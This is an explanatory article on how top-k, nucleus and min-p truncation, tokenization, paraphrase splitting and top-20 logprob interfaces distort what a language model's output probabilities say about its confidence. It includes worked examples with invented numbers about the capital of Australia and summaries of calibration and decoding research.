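# How truncation, tokenization and paraphrase distort what a language model's output probabilities say it believes

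## What does a language model's output distribution say, and about what?

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots write by sampling from these probabilities, one piece at a time. Researchers and engineers also read the probabilities as the model's confidence in what it writes. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra" after a question about the capital of Australia, they might infer that the model is 90% sure that Canberra is the capital.

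That conclusion ignores several complications. Software often discards the less likely continuations before reporting probabilities. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the same answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own share of the probability. Even a number corrected for all of this starts out as a probability of text rather than of a fact about the city of Canberra.

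### From scores to the probability of an answer

The pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual size of a vocabulary as ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Token boundaries may not fall where a reader would put them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example D/EEP/SEE/K and suggests that such splits make letters hard to count. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials.

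For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, their exponentials are 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels, so only the differences between logits matter. Most interfaces report the distribution as logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, so 0.60 becomes −0.51. Since an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability, even if it would make no sense as a continuation. Truncation rules such as top-k and nucleus sampling are designed to remove these unlikely tokens.

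Sampling software also commonly divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 0.5 the three probabilities above become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Only T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

An answer usually takes several tokens, and the chain rule of probability multiplies them together. Each factor is the probability of a token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes a last factor that is easy to forget, the probability that the text stops there:

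P(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁) × p(end | t₁ … tₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Canberra" consists of the tokens "Can" and "berra". If "Can" has probability 0.32, "berra" after it 0.99, and stopping after that 0.95, the complete answer "Canberra" has probability 0.32 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.30. Without the last factor, the product is about 0.32, which is the probability that the answer begins with "Canberra", whether it stops there or continues, as in "Canberra, of course".

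Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score below short ones whether or not they are true. A common remedy is to average the logprobs per token or per character. This makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the averages are no longer probabilities and do not add up to one over all possible answers.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is

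H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely options 3.3 bits. The three-token distribution above has 1.30 bits at T = 1 and 0.86 bits at T = 0.5. Changing the temperature, which has nothing to do with the question, can therefore remove a third of the apparent uncertainty, so an entropy figure is hard to interpret without its temperature.

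### Calibration, before and after post-training

Whether a probability deserves trust is partly a matter of record. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and the same test applies to a model's answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of answers nₘ:

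ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A low ECE does not mean that a model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

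Calibration depends heavily on how developers trained the model. Pretraining adjusts the model to make a huge body of existing text as probable as possible. The result is a base model, which continues text. Post-training makes it follow instructions. Developers first train it on examples of good responses, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a check on the answer.

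Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect base models to be calibrated. If a model puts too much total probability on the strings above some probability cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its fit to the training text. If training has gone far enough that no such simple adjustment helps, this error must be small. The argument covers only a single cut-off, which is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error (ECE).

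A model trained on rewards has no similar protection. In the standard set-up, which Aboulalaâ describes, training would ideally multiply each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Two answers that begin at 0.50 each and differ in reward by 2β end up at 0.88 and 0.12, even if the model has no better evidence for the favoured answer than before.

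In the best-known measurement, from 2023, OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model is well calibrated and that after reinforcement learning its probabilities match its accuracy less closely. Later papers also report that post-training harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes the loss as significant, and according to *BaseCal* (2026), instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can both produce systematic overconfidence. Little has been published about the calibration of today's leading models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

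### Why people read the numbers anyway

One attraction of output probabilities is that a model computes a sentence's probability whenever it produces the sentence, so it doesn't need to be prompted for a statement such as "I am 80% sure".

Companies want to use that signal to catch made-up answers. At the bank BNY, for example, a wrong figure can mislead a customer and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, who work there, compared token probabilities with semantic entropy in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and takes the entropy over the groups. When every sample repeats the same wrong answer, there is only one group and semantic entropy is zero. This happened for 39% of the questions that the models answered with fabrications on one benchmark, and 99% on another.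 Token probabilities helped identify some of these repeated fabrications, but not reliably. Depending on the benchmark, between 21% and 56% of them looked more certain, token by token, than the typical sound answer.

Benchmark scores are often computed from the same logprobs. For a multiple-choice question, the test software can sum each option's logprobs to get its log-likelihood and count the highest as the model's choice. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) lists corrections that testers apply to this score. Some divide it by the number of characters, to offset the penalty on long options. Others subtract the option's log-probability without the question, to offset a general preference for common phrases. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two reasonable set-ups, and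 the rankings largely reversed. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web corpus went from first place to last. The set-ups differed in five respects at once, including the question format and the way of averaging over tasks, so the reversal does not show how much any one correction contributes.

Other researchers use the probabilities to study what a model represents. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, with each model's reactions all written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies per item, each matching a different belief. The models did not write answers; software computed the average logprob of each reply and took the highest as the model's choice. Replies that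 fitted the trained belief rose from 17% of choices, the level of chance, to between 31% and 41%. This test compares only six fixed wordings per item, though Wu and colleagues checked that resemblance to the training text did not account for the result. The models' free writing is more persuasive evidence. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" to factual questions within their knowledge about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

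### Four things a probability can be about

In all of these uses, someone computes the probability of some tokens and draws a conclusion about something else. It helps to distinguish four levels: token sequences, texts, meanings, and propositions about the world.

The chain rule gives the probability of a token sequence by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Truncation sets some of these factors to zero and inflates the others, so it distorts the sequence's probability before anything is inferred from it. An interface that shows only the top few tokens causes a related problem by hiding factors needed for the calculation.

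A text is a string of characters, and more than one token sequence can spell it. For example, D/EEP/SEE/K and eight single-letter tokens both spell DEEPSEEK. The tokenizer produces one of these sequences, but the model gives some probability to the others too. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it. Tokenization distorts the result when someone scores only one sequence and treats its probability as the text's.

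Moving from texts to meanings requires grouping the texts that say the same thing. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". This is paraphrase splitting, where one answer's probability is divided among several wordings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) uses a made-up medical case to show how misleading a single wording can be. One prompt yields "urgent review" at 0.45 and "immediate escalation" at 0.15. A rewording of the prompt with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the probability of the urgent meaning is 0.60 both times. Grouping can be difficult, though. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) ask where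 a string like "probably heads" belongs when the groups are heads and tails.

The remaining step is from meanings to propositions about the world, and the three distortions do not cause the errors there. Wagner and Abend illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text should put 0.60 on "heads" only if its training text reports such tosses faithfully, and people do not write that way. They seldom mention that a banana is yellow, which is presumably why language models are biased towards green ones. A model trained to give correct answers should put nearly all its probability on "heads", because always guessing the likelier side wins most often. Both models could be working as intended without either number being the chance of heads.

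Aboulalaâ makes the general point that pretraining calibrates a model on which token comes next, and that this entails nothing about whether a statement is true. Base models can still do well on multiple-choice tests because the next token in the answer key is the letter of the correct option, so a letter comes next exactly when its option is correct. In ordinary text, what comes next matches what is true only as far as the writers got the fact right and stated it.

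### A running example

This table lists invented probabilities for the complete answers a model might give when asked for the capital of Australia, at temperature 1 and with no truncation.

| Answer (invented example) | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 |
| "Sydney" | 0.35 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.07 |
| All other answers | 0.03 |

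The capital is Canberra, but the most likely single answer in the table is "Sydney". Software that picks the most probable text would return the wrong city, and looking up "Canberra" alone would give a probability of 0.30. Which city is most probable under this distribution, and can we read or compute from it a number that should count as the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital?

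## What do top-k and nucleus sampling do to the distribution?

Most chat software does not sample from the next-token distribution as it stands. At each step it sorts the tokens by probability, keeps some from the top of the list and sets the rest to zero. It then divides the kept probabilities by their sum, the retained mass Z, so that they add up to one again:

q(token) = p(token) / Z for a kept token, and 0 for any other

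The best-known rules differ only in where they cut the list:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, k.
- Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, goes down the list until the kept probabilities add up to at least a threshold p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

The choice of rule can change which answer ranks first. Suppose that each of the invented answers about the capital of Australia begins with a different token, and that the model gives the rest of the answer probability 1 after that token. Truncation then changes the probabilities only at the first token.

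| Answer (invented example) | No truncation | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 | Min-p, fraction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All other answers | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained mass | 1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
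| Total for Canberra | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

(Rounding accounts for small mismatches in the sums.)

With k = 2, Sydney becomes the most probable city because top-k sampling removes two of the three wordings of the right answer. The nucleus rule removes only wrong answers here and raises Canberra's total from 0.55 to 0.61. Neither change reflects what the model learned about Australia. The nucleus rule keeps 0.90 of the probability, more than its threshold of 0.85, because it cannot keep part of a token, and the excess varies from step to step.

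### How the divisions compound

Within a single step, truncation leaves the odds between surviving tokens alone. "Sydney" is 1.17 times as likely as "Canberra" in every column of the table. Over several steps, the odds between texts do change. The chain rule multiplies one factor per token, and truncation divides each factor by the retained mass at that step. A surviving text of n tokens therefore ends up with the probability

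q(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁ … tₙ) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

If every step retains 0.9 of the probability mass, a 20-token text becomes 8.2 times as probable. This boost varies even among texts of the same length, because the retained mass Z at each step depends on the preceding tokens, so truncation distorts comparisons between them.

*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) gives a small example. A model continues "The cat sat on" with two more tokens, and a truncation rule keeps the top two tokens at each step. At the first step it keeps "the", with probability 0.3, and "a", with 0.1, so the retained mass is 0.4. After "the", the two kept tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, for a retained mass of 0.8. After "a", the two kept tokens, one of which is "fence", have only 0.1 each, for a retained mass of 0.2.

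The model gives "The cat sat on a fence" a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Rescaling at each step raises this to 0.01 / (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.125. We could instead add up the probabilities of the four surviving texts, which come to 0.26, and divide by that total once at the end, giving 0.01 / 0.26, or about 0.038. Dividing once preserves the model's odds between texts, so the most likely text remains 18 times as probable as "The cat sat on a fence", whereas rescaling at each step reduces that ratio to 4.5.

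The boost is largest where the rule cut the most probability. For top-k, this happens where the model's probability was most spread out, so reading the rescaled numbers as confidence overstates it most where the model was least certain. The fence text gained more than the likeliest text because no next word was clearly the most likely after "a".

### How large is the distortion?

Kempton and Burrell measured the effect on Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. Starting from the single word "The", they generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts with each of several samplers. For each pair, they calculated how much rescaling at every step shifted the odds between the two texts, compared with rescaling once at the end. They included temperature sampling, which removes no tokens but also rescales at every step. To make the comparison fair, they chose settings at which the three methods rescaled by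 about the same amount on average.

This table gives the factor by which the odds shifted in the median pair.

| Amount of rescaling | Top-k | Temperature | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | about 18,000 (k = 5) | 392 (T = 0.86) | 98 (p = 0.65) |
| Moderate | 26 (k = 50) | 10 (T = 0.95) | 2.6 (p = 0.88) |
| Light | 6.6 (k = 150) | 2.6 (T = 0.98) | 1.4 (p = 0.95) |

Nucleus sampling does best because its retained mass can only vary between the threshold and one. With top-k, the retained mass may be close to one after "The capital of Australia is" and very small after "The". In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) bound the gap between step-by-step and whole-text rescaling, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The gap is at most ln(1/z) per token, where z is the smallest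 mass the rule could ever retain. This limit is about 0.1 for nucleus sampling at 0.9, but about 6.9 for top-k with k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, which is almost no guarantee. Both figures are worst cases, and the one for top-k assumes a model that gives all 50,432 tokens equal probability, which no useful model does.

The large factors in the table build up over many tokens. A factor of 26 over 100 tokens is a little over 3% per token, so an answer of two or three tokens would typically be distorted far less. The prompt "The" also leaves the model about as uncertain as it can be about what comes next, and Kempton and Burrell expect smaller distortion in models that are more certain of their next tokens. They found the same ordering of the three methods in four other small models.

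### Would it be better to divide only once?

In principle, a sampler could rescale probabilities over whole texts by drawing texts from the untruncated model and discarding any that contain a token outside the kept set. But if each step keeps 0.9 of the probability, only about one 100-token text in 38,000 survives, so nearly all the computation is wasted.

Gareev and colleagues got around this by generating texts with ordinary truncated sampling, then accepting or rejecting them one after another so that the final text approximately followed the whole-text distribution. They tested four Pythia models, open research models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared the results with human writing using MAUVE, an automatic score that is higher when a collection of texts resembles a human collection. Whole-text rescaling scored much lower than ordinary truncated sampling. For the largest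 model, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.06 with k = 100, and from 0.51 to 0.11 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The texts were also shorter and more repetitive.

This result does not contradict Kempton and Burrell's finding that whole-text rescaling gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity, because the two teams measured different things. Kempton and Burrell measured quality by the model's own log-likelihood and diversity by entropy, and compared the methods at equal entropy. They prove that whole-text rescaling must do better by those measures, because it preserves the model's own odds among the surviving texts. Gareev and colleagues compared the methods at equal k or p, using MAUVE, which scores diversity as well as quality.

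Length probably matters more. Every extra token is another chance for a text to fall outside the kept set, so whole-text rescaling rarely produces long texts. In some settings its outputs were about a quarter as long as those from ordinary truncation. Kempton and Burrell avoided the problem by fixing the length, at only 15 tokens in this experiment. Gareev and colleagues also point to repetition. When a model is stuck in a loop, it gives the next token in the loop a very high probability, so the retained mass is close to one. Step-by-step rescaling therefore barely raises the loop's probability, while it raises the probability of other texts a lot. Whole-text rescaling removes this disadvantage for repetitive text.

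So the results are compatible. Rescaling at every step distorts the model's odds between texts, and this distortion can improve the output, though neither paper had people judge the texts. It may be right to boost varied texts over repetitive ones, but the boost isn't evidence that the model finds their contents more likely to be true.

### The case for cutting the tail

A stronger defence of truncation is that the probabilities it removes were never trustworthy. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, start from the way training scores a model. The penalty for each token of training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A token with probability zero would bring an infinite penalty if it ever turned up, so a good score requires leaving a little probability on everything. They therefore treat the model's distribution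 as a mixture:

p_model = λ × p_true + (1 − λ) × p_smooth

Here p_true is the distribution of human text, p_smooth is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to one. Truncation is then an attempt to undo the smoothing by guessing which tokens have nonzero probability under p_true.

A little smoothing can do a lot of damage. Suppose 5% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. Each token gets only one in a million, but one draw in twenty comes from the smoothing, so the chance of writing 100 tokens without such a draw is 0.6%. One bad token can also spoil the rest. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. With uniform smoothing added, its output turns to nonsense after the first stray word, because the new context never appeared in the training text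 and only the smoothing is left to draw from.

If this picture is right, the common rules truncate the distribution in the wrong places. GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald". Nucleus sampling at 0.95 then keeps only that word, although people write about other Donalds. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 would do the same, because its threshold would be 0.048 and the other words total only 0.04. Top-k has the opposite problem, because it keeps k tokens even where only one makes sense.

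Hewitt and colleagues propose cutting a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the distribution. Their rule, eta sampling, removes tokens below the threshold

η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−H))

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution in natural-log units. With ε = 0.0009, the threshold stays at 0.0009 until the distribution is as spread out as 33 equally likely tokens, and falls from there. "Donald" keeps several continuations, and an opening like "The" can keep thousands. Human judges found the long documents written this way more plausible than those from earlier rules.

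However, the mixture is an idealisation. Human text may have no true zeros, since almost any word can follow any other in a quotation, a typo or a joke. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a word's true probability can be arbitrarily small, so any cut may remove words people do write. They also say their most tenuous assumption is probably that the model estimates spread-out distributions better than peaked ones.

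Even if the tail is noise, dividing by the retained mass is not necessarily the right way to correct for it. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) shows that top-k with ordinary rescaling is optimal when the goal is to find the distribution closest to the model's, measured by KL divergence, with a fixed penalty for each token kept. Other measures of closeness lead to the same choice of top tokens but divide the probability differently, some giving most of it to the first few tokens and others spreading it more evenly. In the paper's tests on open-ended writing and mathematics, these alternatives performed about as well as ordinary top-k, so performance gives no clear reason to prefer one set of probabilities.

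### Errors that grow with length

There is evidence that untruncated sampling goes wrong in roughly the way Hewitt and colleagues describe. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tests whether models are as uncertain when generating text as they are when predicting human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text, which is the average of −log p over the words people wrote.

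Cao and colleagues tested base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. On human text, the log loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own text, the entropy per token kept rising, because each slightly odd token a model generated became part of its input, making its next predictions less certain and its later tokens odder. Larger models did hardly any better on prose, though improvement was faster on code. At the rate they observed for prose, Cao and colleagues estimate that reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

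They suggest that rare tokens are the cause. Suppose a model's output goes wrong whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the training set has m tokens whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the probability of writing such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is about 1, so the power is about zero and more data barely helps. For the code they used, α is about 1.5 and the power is about −1/3. These predictions were fairly close to the measured rates, but with only three datasets that could be luck.

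Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Cutting the tail makes the log loss infinite as soon as a person uses a word that the rule removed. Whether truncation brings the distribution closer to human text depends on the measure, because it produces fewer sentences that nobody would write but rules out some that people do write. Cao and colleagues prove that a method could in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss, by lowering the probability of tokens that lead to uncertain continuations. It would need a separate predictor for every token and every position, so nobody can use it in practice.

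The finding suggests that it matters where in a text we measure a base model's confidence. A probability computed directly after a human-written question comes from the kind of context the model was trained on, but that may not be true after a thousand tokens of the model's own prose.

### Which distribution is the model's own?

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives greedy decoding, softmax sampling, top-k and nucleus sampling from a single optimisation problem. Each method picks the distribution with the highest average score, subject to some preference, such as for spreading the probability out, or some constraint on which tokens may appear. One could argue that no distribution is privileged, because the model supplies only scores and every distribution over tokens, including the ordinary softmax, depends on someone's choice of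 how to convert them into probabilities.

But training gives a reason to prefer the untruncated distribution for reading a model's confidence. Pretraining computes its loss from the full softmax at temperature 1, and no other distribution in the family has been fitted to text in this way. Kalai and colleagues' argument for why base models should be calibrated applies to that distribution and not to a truncated version of it. The full distribution also stays the same when an operator changes k from 50 to 5. The truncated distribution is the right choice for predicting what a deployed system will write.

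Even so, some probabilities in the raw distribution may not be informative. If the smoothing account is even roughly correct, a token may have a probability of one in a million only because every token gets some probability. A one-in-a-million probability for "prostate" as the capital of Australia should therefore not be read as the model's degree of belief in that answer. The top of the distribution is more trustworthy than the bottom, and many interfaces show only the top.

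### Different texts, similar scores

How much does the choice of sampler matter for what a model ends up saying? Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, found a neat way to measure this. Top-k, nucleus, min-p and most other rules all keep tokens from the top of the same sorted list. At any step, one rule's kept set must therefore contain the other's. (A few rules are exceptions, such as locally typical sampling, which sometimes drops the most likely token.) If the narrower rule retains mass Z_A and the wider one Z_B, the total variation distance between their distributions, meaning the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event, is

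1 − Z_A / Z_B

In the Canberra table, min-p retains 0.80 and nucleus sampling 0.90, so the distance is 1 − 0.80/0.90, or 0.11.

This also gives a way to run both samplers together, called a coupling. A token is drawn under the wider rule. If the narrower rule also allows it, both samplers write it. If not, the narrower sampler draws again, and the two texts continue separately from then on. Each sampler still produces text with the same probabilities as it would alone, but the two stay together as long as possible. The probability that they are still together after T tokens is the average of the product of the ratios Z_A / Z_B over the texts they could have written together. Identical texts get identical marks, so the difference in average accuracy between the samplers cannot exceed the probability that they have separated.

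Small differences between samplers also add up quickly. If two samplers agreed with probability 99.5% at every token, 72% of pairs of outputs would have separated by token 256. Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with nucleus sampling at 0.95 on 200 grade-school mathematics problems, using the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. They found that 73% of pairs had separated by 256 tokens and 93.5% by 1,024. Matching the samplers' average retained mass does not prevent this. In a larger Qwen model, outputs from two rules that both retained about 95% on average still had a 99% chance of separating within 1,024 tokens.

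Accuracy hardly differed between the two samplers. In the 256-token runs, the gap was 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.4), although the bound allowed a gap of 71 points. Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of settings this way, and the largest gap was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. In one example, the two outputs diverged at the ninth token and gave different explanations, but both reached the correct answer, 160.

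The sampler therefore strongly affects the probability of a particular long text, but it may have very little effect on the probability of reaching a right answer. Many texts lead to the same answer, so when truncation removes one, others still lead there. This is a reason to assign confidence to answers rather than to texts, at least when the model works through a problem before answering.

Samplers with equal overall accuracy can still differ in how likely they are to get each question right. For two of the eight pairs of settings, exactly one sampler was right in about a fifth of the paired runs, and each sampler was the right one nearly equally often. Some of that is ordinary randomness, which would also separate two runs of the same sampler. Some of the separation is also irrelevant to the answer, because the models kept writing after giving it. These were also mathematics problems with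 long solutions. A one-line answer gives the model no chance to reach the same answer in another way, and in the Canberra table a harsh cut at a single token is enough to change which city wins. Any measure computed from samples, such as semantic entropy, can change in the same way.

### When truncated text becomes training data

Truncation changes the text a model produces but not its weights, so anyone with access to the model can turn truncation off and compute the original probabilities. But if developers train a model on text from a truncated sampler, turning truncation off in the new model doesn't recover those probabilities.

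*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) tested this by having GPT-2 write a training set, training it on the result and repeating the cycle nine times. In one version the training text came from nucleus sampling at 0.80, and in another from untruncated sampling at temperature 1. Srivastava then measured every model with the same sampler, nucleus at 0.95, so any difference between the versions had to come from the models themselves.

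After training on truncated text, the model's output lost 89% of its distinct words, compared with 29% after training on untruncated text. Srivastava also tracked collision entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that two words drawn at random from the text are the same. With truncated training, it fell from 6.85 to 5.62 bits, which means the chance of a match rose from about 1 in 115 to 1 in 49. With untruncated training, it rose to 7.48 bits, and the chance of a match fell to 1 in 179. In a related run with the truncated sampler, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its log loss) on a held-out novel rose from 50 to 2,189.

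The pattern held in ten settings across five languages and several model families. The truncated version always ended up with lower entropy than the untruncated one. In one setting, an instruction-tuned Qwen model, collision entropy rose even with truncated training. Srivastava traced this to a default penalty on repeated words. With the penalty off, the model narrowed like the others and lost 86% of its distinct words.

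Nine rounds of training without any fresh human text is an extreme case, and most of these models had well under a billion parameters. The untruncated version also lost words and fitted human text less well than before. But after such training, the usual remedy for truncation, turning off the sampler's cut-off, does not bring the lost words back, because the full softmax at temperature 1 is itself the narrowed distribution.

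## What is missing when only the top few probabilities are shown?

Many interfaces report probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, typically the top 20. Unlike cutting off the tail during sampling, this does not change what the model writes, but the user cannot see the rest of the distribution.

In the Canberra example, top-k sampling with k = 2 raised the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" to 0.54 and 0.46. An interface that hides the tail without rescaling the rest would show the original 0.35 and 0.30. The user can subtract their sum from one to get the hidden mass, e = 0.35.

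If we know the hidden mass, we can bound each answer's total probability. Suppose again that each answer begins with a different token and that the rest of the answer follows with probability 1. With the top three tokens visible, the visible wordings of Canberra total 0.45 and the hidden mass is 0.20. Canberra's total could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, and Sydney's from 0.35 to 0.55, so either could be ahead. With the fourth token also visible, Canberra has at least 0.55 and Sydney at most 0.45, so Canberra must be ahead.

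### What interfaces return

In November 2025, the application programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for the top 20 tokens at each position, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) also gives 20 as the limit on most APIs.

Access to output probabilities seems to be shrinking. Plaud and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* that commercial providers increasingly withhold them. On the OpenAI community forum, users ask in a thread active in March 2026 whether GPT-5.2 has lost logprob support, and a thread from January contains a report that logprobs come back empty when the user requests structured output. These are users' reports, not statements from OpenAI.

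People who run open models themselves have fewer restrictions. The serving program vLLM is often set to return 20 logprobs per position, but Sneiderman obtained about 99,000 from it (*What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, 2026). Hugging Face Transformers, a library for running models locally, can return the logits for the whole vocabulary.

Even a displayed probability can be ambiguous, because software may record it before or after adjusting the logits. In the earlier three-token example, an interface could report the top token's probability as 0.60 (raw), 0.78 (at temperature 0.5) or 0.67 (under top-k with k = 2). vLLM and Transformers let the user choose between raw and processed values. To check whether a hosted model's logprobs reflect the temperature setting, one can send the same prompt at two temperatures and see whether they change by more than the usual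 noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes API logprobs as usually non-deterministic.

If the reported logprobs were computed after temperature scaling, multiplying the difference between two of them by the temperature T recovers the original log odds between those two tokens. But recovering the original probabilities requires a sum over all tokens, including the hidden ones.

Some APIs also let users add a bias to a token's logit, which once let them recover probabilities outside the top few. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by exp(b), so a large bias could lift a hidden token into the visible list. If a bias of 10 raised a token's probability to 0.5, its original odds were about 1 to 22,000. According to *llm api probs*, OpenAI prevented this by returning logprobs from before the bias is applied.

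Plaud and colleagues use the bias without needing any logprobs. Suppose a model is choosing between "yes" and "no" and the software always picks the likelier token. A bias of −2.2 on "yes" divides its odds by nine, so if the software still picks "yes", the original probability of "yes" was above 0.9. Testing such a threshold takes only one query per question.

### How wrong can the entropy be?

Entropy depends on every token, so it is the measure most exposed to a hidden tail. It splits into three parts:

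H = H₂(e) + (1 − e) × H_visible + e × H_hidden

H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of whether the next token is in the visible list at all. H_visible and H_hidden are the entropies of the two groups after rescaling each to add up to one. The user can compute everything except H_hidden, which is largest when the hidden tokens are all equally likely and can never exceed log₂ V for a vocabulary of V tokens. Using H_visible as the estimate therefore gives an error of at most

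H − H_visible ≤ e log₂ V + H₂(e)

Meng, Zhao and Run (2026) prove this bound in *AdaKP*. With 5% of the probability hidden and a vocabulary of 150,000, the two terms are 0.86 and 0.29 bits. In the worst case, the hidden 5% could therefore conceal 1.15 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the 1 bit in a fair coin toss. This is about 0.8 nats, the natural-log unit that many papers use. Meng and colleagues quote about 0.6 nats, which is the first term alone.

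H_visible can't overestimate the true entropy if the visible tokens are the k most probable ones. Meng and colleagues prove this when the hidden mass e is at most 1/k. They warn that the estimate can be too high when e is larger, for example when one very probable token is hidden behind a list of nearly equal ones, but a genuine top-k list would include that token. Since no hidden token can be more probable than the last visible one, each has probability at most (1 − e)/k. H_hidden is therefore at least log₂(ke/(1 − e)), while H_visible is at most log₂ k. Putting both bounds into the formula shows that the true entropy exceeds H_visible by at least −log₂(1 − e).

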